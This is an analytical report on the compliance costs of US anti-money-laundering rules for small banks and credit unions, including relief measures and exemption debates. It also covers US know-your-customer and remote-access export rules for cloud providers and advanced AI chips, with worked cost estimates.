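Surveys by Bank Director, a publication for bank boards, suggest that potential sellers cite regulation more often than people whose banks were sold. In the *2017 Bank M&A Survey*, a quarter of the 206 executives and directors were open to selling, and 54 percent of these potential sellers gave regulatory costs as a reason. In McCormick's *2016 Bank M&A Survey*, 27 percent of people who had been executives or directors of a bank sold between 2012 and 2015 named the regulatory burden as a primary motive. The same share named limited growth, and 55 percent said that shareholders wanted to cash out.

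The gap between 54 and 27 percent is imprecise because the questions were worded differently and the banks were not the same. But people who have completed a sale know what decided it, while those still considering one may name whatever annoys them most. Regulation is also a more comfortable explanation than poor results or a lack of successors. Even an honest answer of "regulation" covers capital rules, mortgage disclosures and much else besides AML.

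More recent answers suggest that regulation is not what leads small banks to consider selling. Community bankers worried less about it in 2025 than in 2024, yet the share that had received and seriously considered an acquisition offer in the previous 12 months rose from 6 to 12.4 percent, according to American Banker's *Community bankers say regulations no longer such big concern*. Lighter regulation may even speed up consolidation if it makes mergers easier to complete. In September 2026, the FDIC proposed new timelines for merger reviews, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*. AML rules can slow consolidation, since a large bank with a poor AML record may have to wait for merger approval.

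### Who gains and who loses

Large banks gained deposits and loans in the exposed counties. Relative to small banks and other counties, they made about 14 percent more small-business loans there under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. They also made about 7 percent more loans guaranteed by the Small Business Administration, and 15 to 20 percent more mortgages and home improvement loans. All of these loans suit large banks because head-office staff can assess them from standard documents, collateral or a government guarantee.

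Borrowers as a group do not seem to have lost credit. Total small-business lending and mortgage lending to buy or refinance homes did not change significantly in exposed counties relative to less exposed ones, and home improvement lending rose. However, the small-business totals leave out many loans by the banks that were retreating, because banks with less than roughly $1.1 billion in assets did not have to report their loans under the Community Reinvestment Act in those years. The data on guaranteed loans and mortgages cover small lenders better, but they exclude ordinary unsecured loans to local shops.

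The most likely losers are borrowers whose businesses look poor on paper but whose bankers know them well. Farmers may be among them, since the smallest banks lend heavily to farms. In its 2005 article, the FDIC called the evidence mixed on whether consolidation would leave small businesses and farms short of credit. The drug-trafficking study doesn't resolve the question for farms, because its exposed counties are often urban and it doesn't measure farm lending.

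Local economies in the exposed counties did better on several measures after 2012. The number of business establishments grew by about 1 percent more than elsewhere, and by about 2 percent more among those with 20 to 99 employees. Median asking prices for homes rose by about 5 percent more, although an index covering all homes, not only those for sale, rose by less than 2 percent. The higher prices benefited existing homeowners but not renters or first-time buyers.

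The results for jobs are odd. Total employment did not change, but employment at establishments with 20 to 99 workers appeared to fall by about 13 percent even as the number of these establishments rose. Ağca and colleagues suggest that new firms start smaller, but an average fall that large within a narrow size group is hard to believe. It might come from how the researchers handled missing employment figures. The doubt about urban counties also applies here, because house prices and new businesses recovered strongly in many cities after the financial crisis.

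The researchers suggest that lending may have improved because the small banks that withdrew were less efficient or had weaker compliance. Their evidence for this is thin, since banks with earlier cease-and-desist orders over AML were no more likely than others to leave exposed counties. Mortgage delinquencies did not change significantly, so large banks don't seem to have lent recklessly to win the business.

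Research from other countries also gives reason for caution about the benefits. Huber (2021) examined German banks that grew through consolidation in the 1950s. Firms did not grow faster after their bank became bigger, and firms that outsiders found hard to assess grew more slowly, while bank managers' salaries rose. In Colombia, Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams found that stricter AML rules reduced deposits in areas with a lot of drug trafficking. The affected banks then cut lending elsewhere, which hurt small firms that depended on them. Neither study tested whether AML costs helped large banks replace small ones, so the evidence for that still comes almost entirely from the United States after 2012.

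## How have rules been lightened for small institutions, and what happened?

US regulators have rarely exempted small banks from AML rules. Instead, they have let banks match their work to their risk, eased examinations, dropped a repeated check and allowed banks to share staff. No regulator has published an estimate of how much any of these changes saves a small bank. Some mainly reduce work that grows with a bank's business, so they do little to lower the fixed cost that burdens the smallest banks most. Exempting banks by size would remove that cost, but a few very small institutions have handled very large amounts of risky money.

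### Matching duties to risk

A small bank with local customers and simple products can already do much less than a large one. It can monitor accounts without special software, make compliance part of one employee's job and review low-risk customers only when something changes. It still needs a written programme with all four required elements, and it must report large cash transactions and check its records for names on FinCEN's lists.

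The rules don't specify exactly the minimum a bank must do, so it has to guess what its examiner will accept. Commenters on a 2024 proposal feared that examiners would penalise banks for moving effort away from low-risk customers, according to FinCEN's proposed programme rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (April 2026). The Treasury Secretary has criticised supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation".

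Such expectations can make optional work effectively mandatory. Many banks wrote up their reasons whenever they investigated an alert and decided not to file a SAR. The community bank in GAO's study that investigated 60 alerts and filed nine SARs in a year would have had 51 such decisions to write up. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking agencies confirmed that no rule requires these write-ups.

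Suppose a small bank reviews 500 low-risk customers every year, at 20 minutes each. Dropping the reviews would save about 167 hours, or $6,300 at the hourly cost of $38 implied by FinCEN's SAR estimate. But if the bank sees a 10 percent chance that an examiner will object, and expects fixing the problem to cost $80,000, the expected cost is $8,000. That is more than it would save, so it keeps the reviews. A bank with 5,000 such customers would save $63,000. At the same 10 percent risk, it would gain by dropping the reviews unless fixing the problem cost more than $630,000. Relief that depends on an examiner's judgement can therefore be worth more to a larger bank, which can also afford lawyers to defend its choices.

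To reduce this risk, FinCEN has proposed separating the design of a programme from its execution. A bank would have to establish a programme that fits its risks and then carry it out "in all material respects". If the design was sound, regulators could take enforcement or significant supervisory action only if failures in execution were significant or systemic.

The banking agencies would also have to give FinCEN at least 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action and consider its views. The Federal Reserve's version of the rule leaves out this duty to consult, according to the law firm Davis Polk's client note *Proposed AML/CFT program rules provide new framework for AML/CFT supervision and enforcement* (2026).

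The protection would not cover failures of design, which regulators could take to include not updating a programme when a bank's risks change significantly. FinCEN gives the example of an institution that keeps treating a new type of customer as low-risk after its own testing shows that those customers are high-risk. A community bank with no specialist on its staff could easily make this mistake after taking on a few cheque cashers.

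One part of the proposal would clearly help small institutions by letting senior management approve the programme instead of the board. Credit unions had objected to a 2024 plan for more board oversight because many of their directors are volunteers.

FinCEN expects the net change in cost to be hard to distinguish from zero, partly because it can't tell how many institutions would change what they do. It estimates that the average bank or credit union spends about $598,700 a year on its programme and the median one $414,300. These figures are weighted by size, so they are a poor guide to what the smallest institutions spend. Even if the rule saved every institution 5 percent, the two tiny credit unions in GAO's study would save only $700 to $800 a year.

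FinCEN also considered giving small institutions an extra year to comply, because they do more work by hand and may have to renegotiate contracts with outside providers. But the new rule might let them stop doing some work. FinCEN could not tell which effect would be larger, so it decided against the extra year.

Comments on the proposal closed on June 9, 2026, and FinCEN had not issued a final rule by late November. Gayed wrote that month that the agency had deferred a bigger companion to its beneficial-owner proposal, presumably this rule. The rule would take effect 12 months after final publication, so small banks can't expect to benefit from it before late 2027.

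### Lighter examinations

Regulators can also keep the same requirements but check compliance less closely. On November 24, 2025, the OCC issued reduced AML examination procedures for community banks, effective for examinations starting on or after February 1, 2026. Examiners may base some of their conclusions on a bank's independent test if it was satisfactory. They can decide whether to test individual transactions or only review reports and other analysis. If the bank's risks haven't changed significantly, they may reuse their previous conclusions about training and the compliance officer for one examination cycle.

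Regulators examine a bank's AML programme every 12 to 18 months. A bank that benefits from the last of these changes could therefore go two to three years between reviews of its training. Its staff would spend less time gathering records and answering questions, but the OCC has not estimated how much less.

The change is part of a wider reduction in supervision. OCC's *Examinations* (2025) limits required community bank examination activities to those mandated by statute or regulation, starting January 1, 2026. The agency justifies the AML procedures on the grounds that community banks generally present a low risk of money laundering.

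The practical effect is less clear. Davis Polk (2025) found that the new procedures mostly restate the manual that all federal bank examiners already use, although they add discretion in a few areas. Examiners may also increase their scrutiny if they think a bank's risk profile calls for it, American Banker reported. A bank can't know in advance what its examiner will decide, so it will probably keep its records ready for a full examination. It would then save some time during the examination but little in the rest of the year.

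If examiners rely on a bank's independent test, some of their costs could also shift to the bank. A basic test may satisfy the rule but be too thin for an examiner to rely on. Suppose a bank pays $14,000 for its test, the average in GAO's study for banks that hired auditors, and a more thorough one costs $20,000. The better test would be worth buying only if it saved more than $6,000 of staff time during the examination, or about 158 hours at $38 an hour. A very small bank is unlikely to spend that long on an AML examination.

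The OCC's procedures also reach few of the institutions that complain most about the burden. By FinCEN's count, the OCC supervises 895 of the 8,623 federally regulated banks and credit unions, or about one in ten. Many of the smallest institutions are credit unions, which have a different regulator, and other regulators don't have to follow the OCC's procedures. A national bank with $29 billion in assets qualifies for the same relief as one with $50 million, so the change doesn't narrow the gap in burden between them.

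Lighter examinations can let a weak programme go unnoticed for longer. The OCC has also stopped collecting data on community banks' money-laundering risk (OCC, 2025). This spares banks a form, but it removes a way to spot the unusual small bank that is not low-risk, just as the agency is asking examiners to rely more on a bank's risk profile.

### Dropping a repeated check for everyone

In February 2026, a FinCEN order ended the requirement to recheck a company's beneficial owners each time it opens a new account, and the proposal of November 2026 would make that change permanent. The change helps institutions of every size. The American Bankers Association strongly supported the February order, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026). The relief is optional, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief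 to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*, so a bank can keep repeating the checks if changing its procedures is too much trouble.

FinCEN expects the November proposal to reduce total costs but gives no dollar figure. It assumes that 8,988 banks and credit unions and 5,566 other financial firms open about 5.46 million new company accounts a year. If a third of those accounts belong to existing customers and each repeated check takes half an hour, ending the repeats would save roughly 910,000 hours a year, or $35 million at $38 an hour. That is about $2,400 per institution, or 0.4 percent of what FinCEN estimates the average bank spends on its programme.

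The average is misleading, though, because FinCEN's estimate assumes that every institution opens the same number of company accounts. Using FinCEN's other assumptions, the largest bank in GAO's study, with 36,000 new company accounts, would save about $228,000 a year, or between 1 and 1.5 percent of its direct AML costs. The small credit union that opened only one would save $19 if that account belonged to an existing customer, and otherwise nothing. The change lowers the variable cost of compliance but not the fixed cost, so most of the savings go to banks with many business customers.

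Banks could already make this saving under the February order, so the proposal mainly adds certainty. That has some value, because a bank that changes its procedures and systems to suit an order may have to change them back if a later government withdraws the order.

The proposal's stricter identification rule for beneficial owners would also add some work. The proposal would let banks ask about immigration status, but WilmerHale warns that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may examine a bank's reasons for asking. A large bank can have its lawyers write a policy and spread the expense over thousands of accounts, while a small bank may prefer not to ask. Banks could also obtain owners' details from outside sources if the person opening the account certifies that the details are accurate, which would mainly help banks that already buy such data.

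A bank may now learn about a change of owner much later, which is the weakness of the design. Suppose the restaurant company from the first section opens a checking account, and its 60 percent shareholder then sells the stake to a stranger. Under the old rule, the bank would have found out when the company opened a savings account. Now it may not find out until a transaction looks odd or a periodic review is due. FinCEN judged that the relief was unlikely to undermine the system, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses. But *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) notes that the government has also stopped collecting most ownership information itself. The bank's check is therefore often the only one left.

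### Sharing compliance staff

Sharing staff addresses the fixed cost more directly. In October 2018 FinCEN and the federal bank and credit union regulators confirmed in the *Interagency Statement on Sharing Bank Secrecy Act Resources* that banks may cooperate on AML work. Two or more banks could draft policies together, hire one instructor to train all their staff, or have an employee of one bank test another's programme. The regulators considered this most suitable for community banks with simple operations and low risk.

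A bank that needs a specialist only part of the time could save a lot by sharing one. In the earlier example, hiring a first full-time officer raised a bank's compliance cost from 0.8 to 1.5 percent of operating expenses. If the bank shared the officer equally with two other banks, the cost would rise only to about 1.0 percent.

Banks could also save money by testing each other's anti-money-laundering programs. An employee who spends 40 hours testing a neighbouring bank costs about $1,500, while an auditor charges about $14,000 on average. The smallest credit unions would save much less, because they pay far less than $14,000 for their tests. Two banks that test each other also have a reason to be lenient, so an examiner may decide not to rely on the result.

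The compliance officer is the most valuable person for banks to share and the most difficult. The officer handles SARs, which are confidential and which a bank generally may not show to an unrelated bank. The officer also coordinates compliance day to day, which is hard to do at three banks at once. The 2018 statement warned about both problems. Each bank remains fully responsible for its own programme, so its directors have to supervise someone who also works for other banks.

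Competition is also an obstacle, because the banks that could most easily share an employee are close to each other and often compete for the same customers. A shared employee who monitored accounts or rated customers would learn who a rival's best customers are. Drafting policies and training staff would reveal much less, but these tasks are a smaller part of the cost.

No regulator seems to have counted how many banks have used the statement. GAO's case studies cover 2018, so they are too early to show any effect. Banks were already allowed to buy compliance services from consultants, and many credit unions get them through service companies they jointly own. Joint arrangements between banks may be less appealing in practice than in theory because a vendor's clients can share its specialists without having to trust their competitors.

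### What a size threshold does to banks near it

US law has no small-bank exemption from the AML programme requirement. Such an exemption would immediately save those banks most of their fixed compliance costs, and Congress or FinCEN would have to set a size limit.

An exemption for small businesses, as the law usually defines them, would cover most of the industry. The definition includes banks with up to $850 million in assets, and the credit union regulator treats credit unions with less than $100 million as small. By these definitions, about 5,600 of the 8,623 federally regulated banks and credit unions (65 percent) are small, according to figures in FinCEN's April proposal. Of all the businesses the proposal covers, including money services businesses and their agents, 98 percent are small.

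A limit also gives firms a reason to stay below it. The best evidence comes from studies of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which applied several stricter rules to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervises these banks, and they can't charge shops as much when customers pay by debit card. Banks above $10 billion also had to run stress tests until Congress raised the limit for that rule in 2018. None of these is an AML rule, so the studies show how banks react to size limits in general, not what an AML limit would do.

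Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors Around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below the new thresholds held back their growth after the law passed. Other banks grew past them. Bindal, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2020), in *Bank Regulatory Size Thresholds, Merger and Acquisition Behavior, and Small Business Lending*, found that banks approaching a threshold became more likely to buy other banks. Both reactions are responses to the extra cost of crossing a threshold, because a bank that is going to pay that cost anyway wants to be big enough to spread it.

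Suppose crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank $10 million a year, mostly in lost card fees, and the bank earns 1 percent on its assets. It would need another $1 billion in assets to earn that money back. Growing from $9.9 billion to $10.1 billion would reduce its profit, so it either stops at $9.9 billion or buys a bank with at least $1 billion in assets. A rule meant to spare smaller banks can therefore lead to more mergers, although many other causes of consolidation are probably more important.

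Banks' reluctance to grow past a regulatory size threshold can also show how much they think the rules cost. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023) measured how many more banks than expected sat just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds and used a model to estimate the cost that would explain the excess. They found that the cost was substantial but much lower than the banks' own estimates. The result doesn't cover AML, but it is a reason to be careful with surveys in which bankers estimate their own compliance costs.

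An asset threshold for lighter AML rules would probably distort growth much less than the $10 billion threshold, because crossing it would cost much less. Suppose a credit union earned 1 percent on assets and avoided $15,000 a year in AML costs by staying below $50 million. It would need only $1.5 million of extra assets to make up the cost of crossing. With a threshold of $850 million, a bank earning the same return might avoid $200,000 a year and would need another $20 million, or 2.4 percent of its size. Some banks might wait a year before crossing such a threshold, but few would merge to get past it.

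Regulators could reduce the distortion further by phasing in the duties. A bank that crosses the limit could start with basic controls and add independent testing a year or two later. But this would make the rules more complicated, and small banks would have to pay someone to follow them.

### A credit union with five employees

The stronger objection to exempting small banks is that a bank's size is a poor guide to how much criminal money could pass through it. In November 2014 FinCEN fined North Dade Community Development Federal Credit Union, in Miami Gardens, Florida. The credit union had about $4 million in assets and five employees, making it small even compared with the smallest institutions in GAO's study.

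North Dade was supposed to serve people in its own neighbourhood, but through an outside vendor it provided accounts to 56 money services businesses, many of them far outside its area. In 2013 it sent more than $1 billion in wire transfers, about 250 times its assets, and handled roughly $980 million in cheques deposited electronically and $55 million in cash orders. Some of the money went to countries with a high risk of money laundering.

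FinCEN found serious deficiencies in every part of the credit union's AML programme and fined it $300,000. That was about 7 percent of its assets, or more than seven years of profit at a 1 percent return on assets. But a 0.03 percent fee on the wire transfers would have brought in the same amount in one year, so a few risky customers can be worth more to a very small institution than all its ordinary business.

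Any exemption based on assets would have covered North Dade unless the limit was below $4 million. Assets are the loans and other investments that an institution holds at a particular moment, so money that arrives in the morning and leaves in the afternoon hardly affects them. An exemption could also attract launderers, because they could identify the exempt banks from public reports.

Most credit unions of that size presumably handle little besides local paycheques and car loans, and one case isn't enough to tell how common the exceptions are. But an exception can move very large sums, as this one did. If one small credit union in 1,000 moved $1 billion a year and each of the others moved $10 million, that one would account for 9 percent of all the money.

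A better exemption would depend on what a bank does as well as its size. For example, it could cover banks with less than $50 million in assets, no money services businesses among their customers and only a few foreign transfers a month. North Dade would have failed this test on its first day with the vendor. But to show that it qualified, a bank would still need to know its customers and count its transfers, which is some of the work the exemption was meant to remove. A regulator would also have to check the claim, because a bank that profits from risky customers has a reason to describe itself as low-risk.

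The North Dade case also suggests that outsourcing too much is risky. The credit union relied on a vendor, itself a money services business, to deal with the riskiest customers. A shared specialist or a consultant can lower a small bank's costs, but someone at the bank has to know enough to notice problems such as a five-person office sending $1 billion abroad.

### An exemption that FinCEN ended

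When the USA PATRIOT Act extended the AML programme requirement in 2002, FinCEN postponed it for banks without a federal regulator, most of which were small. These included some state-chartered trust companies, privately insured credit unions and international banks in Puerto Rico. They didn't need a full AML programme, but they still had to report suspicious activity and large cash transactions.

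The temporary exemption lasted 18 years, until FinCEN issued a final rule ending it in September 2020. The rule gave the banks until March 2021 to set up anti-money-laundering programmes, identify their customers and check the beneficial owners of companies. The agency argued that the exemption made these banks attractive to criminals. It expected the extra cost to be modest because the banks already had some of the necessary procedures.

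This exemption depended on a bank's supervisor rather than its size, but most of the banks it covered were small. FinCEN now counts 365 such institutions and classes 99.7 percent of them as small. The programme requirement would have been most useful at these institutions because no federal bank examiner visited them.

In 2023 FinCEN fined Bancrédito, an international bank in Puerto Rico, $15 million, partly for failing to set up the programme that the 2020 rule required. The bank had also failed to report suspicious transactions, which was illegal even under the exemption, so the case doesn't prove that the exemption caused the problem. But a bank with no programme is less likely to notice transactions it has to report.

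### Ready-made programmes in Australia

Australia has gone in the opposite direction and extended its AML rules to many more small firms. A law passed in November 2024 covers lawyers, accountants, conveyancers, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones from July 1, 2026. The regulator, AUSTRAC, expected this to add about 80,000 or more businesses to the fewer than 20,000 it already supervised. Many of the new businesses are sole practitioners or have only a few employees, and the law doesn't exempt them for being small. It applies only to particular services, such as handling a property sale or setting up a company, so a lawyer who only appears in court doesn't need an AML programme.

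To help with the cost, AUSTRAC published free starter kits for small, simple businesses in several of these professions. Each kit contains a model risk assessment, policies and forms for checking customers, which a firm adapts to its own work. AUSTRAC has in effect done once some of the work that every firm would otherwise have to do, whatever its size. If a kit saved each of 50,000 firms 20 hours of drafting, they would save a million hours in total, and small firms would save the most time relative to their size.

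A kit doesn't reduce the work for each customer. An estate agent still has to identify buyers and sellers, train staff and report suspicions. A firm may also fill in the forms without thinking about its own risks and end up with the kind of "paper program" that FinCEN wants to prevent. But a standard form makes it clearer to a small firm what the regulator expects, whereas an American community bank that designs its own programme has to guess how an examiner will judge it.

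The Australian rules have been in force for only five months, so it is too early to know whether the kits have kept costs down or whether small firms detect much crime. The first inspections should show whether AUSTRAC accepts a properly completed kit. If it does, small firms can safely do the minimum, but if inspectors ask for more, firms will start hiring consultants and lose much of the saving.

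## What have governments asked of cloud providers, and what would it cost them?

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would make cloud providers identify their foreign customers much as banks do, but it seems never to have finished it. In November 2026 it brought a narrower one into force, which makes some supplies of advanced AI chips depend on which customers rent the computing power and where those customers' parent companies are. The department's estimates for the 2024 proposal come to between $10,000 and $93,000 a year per provider, plus set-up costs, which is probably too low for a provider that has to build its checks from scratch. Under the 2026 rule, the checks are likely to cost an operator much less than the business it may lose.

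### The 2024 proposal

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and networks over the internet. Hackers use these services because they can open an account, carry out an attack and move to another provider before investigators identify them. An executive order in January 2021 required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers. Another, in October 2023, added duties concerning foreign resellers and AI.

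The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would require every US provider of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing on which customers can run their own software) to have a written customer identification programme. The proposal would also cover free trials and US companies that resell another provider's service.

Suppose a games company in Vietnam, owned 60 and 40 percent by its two founders, wants to rent servers from a provider in Ohio. Under the proposal, the provider would collect the company's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the internet addresses from which it uses the account. It would collect the same details for both founders, because anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a customer, or has substantial control over it, counts as a beneficial owner. It would then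 verify all three identities until it had a reasonable belief about who they were, the same standard that applies to banks. If it couldn't, it might have to refuse or close the account. The provider would keep its records for two years after the account was closed or last used.

If the company and its owners were American, the provider wouldn't have to verify their identities, but it would have to check carefully enough to be sure they were American.

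Providers would also have three continuing duties:

- They could sell only through foreign resellers that ran a similar programme. If a provider had evidence that a reseller was failing to do so, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.
- Every year they would have to certify to the department that they had updated their programme, and report how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.
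- They would have to report foreign customers who used their service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department would define such models later.

In some ways this is lighter than what a bank must do. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. It asked for comments on compulsory audits but didn't propose them, whereas a bank must have its programme independently tested.

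### The official cost estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security multiplied the hours it expected each task to take by an hourly cost of $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Both figures are average wages, doubled to cover benefits and overheads. The results per provider are as follows:

| Task | How often | Cost per provider |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | Once | $1,806 |
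| Developing the programme | Once | $9,440 |
| Checking 100 to 1,000 new accounts | Every year | $3,894 to $38,940 |
| Updating the programme | Every year | $4,872 to $39,624 |
| Annual certification | Every year | $1,729 to $3,617 |
| Educating foreign resellers | Once | $15,730 |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | Every year | $4,084 to $11,000 |

The Bureau expected only a quarter to three-quarters of providers to have the last two costs. A provider without those two would spend about $11,200 at the start and $10,500 to $82,200 a year. A provider with all the costs would spend about $27,000 at the start and $14,600 to $93,200 a year.

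The Bureau estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is so wide mainly because the Bureau didn't know how many companies the rule would cover. Its low count is 25 core providers, 20 of which it expected to need a new programme. Its high count of 1,837 adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the Bureau thought most of them don't resell cloud services.

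About 99 percent of those resellers have no more than 500 employees, so most of the companies in the high estimate are small. The Bureau noted that four large providers dominate the cloud market, but it couldn't tell how many small ones there were. It considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could then use them to reach the rest of the network. The North Dade case suggests the same objection to exempting small credit unions.

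Under the proposal, a provider could fit its programme to its size and risks, and a company that only resells could adopt its supplier's programme. Any provider could apply for an exemption if it had a good enough system for deterring abuse. The cost estimate does not account for the exemption or the option to adopt a supplier's programme, so it may be too high for some resellers.

The figures also imply a large fixed cost. Even on the low estimates, a provider would pay $6,601 a year to update and certify its programme, regardless of how many customers it has, plus $39 for each new account. That comes to about $105 per new account for a provider that opens 100 a year, and about $46 for one that opens 1,000.

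### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) asked the department to withdraw the proposal. Most of the coalition's members are small and medium-sized companies, including web hosts, data centres and cloud providers, so it had an interest in making the costs look high.

One of the coalition's stronger objections concerns how many companies the rule would cover. It argued that the definition of infrastructure as a service was vague enough to include blog platforms and online storage. It pointed out that a better-fitting census category, hosting and data processing, contains over 17,000 entities. If all of them had to comply, the total at the Bureau's own unit costs would be roughly $180 million to $1.4 billion a year, excluding the costs for foreign resellers. Not every company in that category rents out computing power, but the Bureau's low estimate of 25 providers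 looks implausible for such a broad definition.

The coalition also objected to the $39 estimate for checking an account, which assumes 20 minutes of work. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks by the software company Fenergo, in which a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The comparison is misleading because those must be reviews of large corporate clients, not of people who want to rent a server. Nearly all the banks in the survey had between 500 and 3,000 employees working on these checks, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Even at a bank with 500 such employees and 4,000 reviews, each employee would complete only eight a month.

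GAO's case studies are a better guide to ordinary accounts. The US banks in them spent an average of $15 on due diligence per new account, so the official estimate of $39 is not obviously too low for a simple customer. But opening a business account took the banks over an hour on average. At the Bureau's rate of $118 an hour, opening an account for a typical company would cost about three times the official estimate, and more for a company with several layers of foreign owners.

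Cloud providers would also start from less information. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, they rarely ask who owns a corporate customer, and many collect little beyond what they need for payment. To find out which customers are foreign, they would have to ask every customer. If a customer came through a reseller, the reseller might have the contact and payment details and not want to share them with a provider that could take the customer away.

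The largest disagreement is over the cost of setting up the programme. One member of the coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million, about 100 times the Bureau's figure of $9,440. Spread over ten years, as in the Bureau's method, this comes to about $133,000 a year, more than the highest official estimate for all the annual tasks combined.

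The $1 million figure comes from a single company, and the coalition gave no breakdown. But the official estimate must be too low for some providers, because it includes hours for managers and lawyers but none for engineers. A provider whose sign-up page asks only for an email address and a card number would have to change that page, connect it to an identity-checking service and store copies of documents securely. A company that buys a ready-made service might do this for far less than $1 million, but it would still have to spend something.

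The coalition doubted that providers could report AI training at all. It argued that they can't normally see what customers run on rented machines, and that the proposal didn't define which models counted. A provider would have to trust its customers' answers or report nearly every foreign customer working on AI. Civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation would encourage providers to report too much.

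Finally, the coalition warned that customers would leave for foreign providers that asked fewer questions. Neither side estimated this loss. The proposal would not apply to the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, so a large company might keep such customers by serving them through a foreign subsidiary, which a small company without one couldn't do.

The Bureau does not seem to have issued a final rule by late 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the October 2023 order, which had required the department to propose the AI training reports and the duties on foreign resellers. The identity checks are based on the January 2021 order, which Trump issued on the last full day of his first term. That order still appears to be in force, so the department could revive this part of the proposal.

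### The remote-access rule

The rule now in force covers chips and affects cloud customers indirectly. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but for years a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

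The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the export restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

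The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to re-export or transfer them abroad, if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 of them, or about 330 of the newer, faster B200.

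In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the authorities can infer it when someone deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier therefore can't escape the rule by asking no questions, and will probably pass its questions on to the company that runs the data centre.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes that the rule also applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers above the limit after the chips arrive, even if the company that has the chips took no part in the original sale. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

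### What an operator has to find out

The operator first needs to know where a customer has its headquarters and who its ultimate parent is, whereas a bank looks for beneficial owners. Suppose a software company in Singapore belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which belongs to a listed company in Shenzhen with thousands of small shareholders. No individual owns 25 percent, so a bank would record a manager but no owner. The software company still counts towards the limit because its ultimate parent is in China.

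Conversely, if a Chinese citizen living in Singapore owns a company there outright, a bank has to record that person as the beneficial owner. The export rule would apparently not cover this customer, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters.

Some operators already had to ask about parent companies. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with an ultimate parent in China or the other listed countries. A January rule on exports of chips such as the H200 to China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires licence applicants to certify that remote users are subject to know-your-customer checks, and to list the users with parents in certain countries. The November rule adds less work for operators that already answer such questions.

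Next, the operator has to add up the computing power these customers use. It must count "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. For example, a customer with a Chinese parent might rent 300 H200 chips at each of three sites. Those chips provide about 4.7 million TPP per site, well below the limit. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million, which puts the operator over the limit.

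Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. That could keep the total down, but an operator that can't move work between sites needs more spare chips for busy periods.

The operator's work also depends on whether the limit applies to each customer or to all such customers together. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power provided to "companies", while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity". If the limit applies to each customer, the operator only has to investigate those that rent hundreds of chips. If it applies to the total, 80 customers with ten H200s each could exceed it, and the operator would have to check the parents of quite small customers. The word "aggregate" in the rule suggests a total. The Bureau is accepting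 comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so it may still clarify this.

Customers that resell computing power or use it on someone else's behalf are probably the hardest to check. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" the listed companies, so an operator can't safely check only the customer named in the contract.

### What the remote-access rule might cost

The Bureau's announcement gives no cost estimate, but the Bureau's hourly rates from 2024 allow a rough one. If an operator has 40 large customers, and establishing each one's ultimate parent takes ten hours of a manager's time and five of a lawyer's, the cost is $1,965 per customer, or about $79,000 in total. At $4,500 each, the highest figure in the survey of global banks, the total would be $180,000. That survey is more relevant here than it was to the 2024 proposal, because a company that rents hundreds of AI chips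 is more like a bank's corporate client than like someone starting a website.

If an H200 rents for $2 an hour, a customer at the limit, with 760 of them in constant use, brings in about $13.3 million a year. An operator that loses such a customer because the operator can't get a licence or the customer won't wait for one loses 74 times what it would spend on checking all 40 customers. As with the banks that turned away cheque cashers, the largest cost may be lost revenue that doesn't appear in a compliance budget.

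The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. It exempts buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. A local operator in Malaysia may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor's subsidiary does not need.

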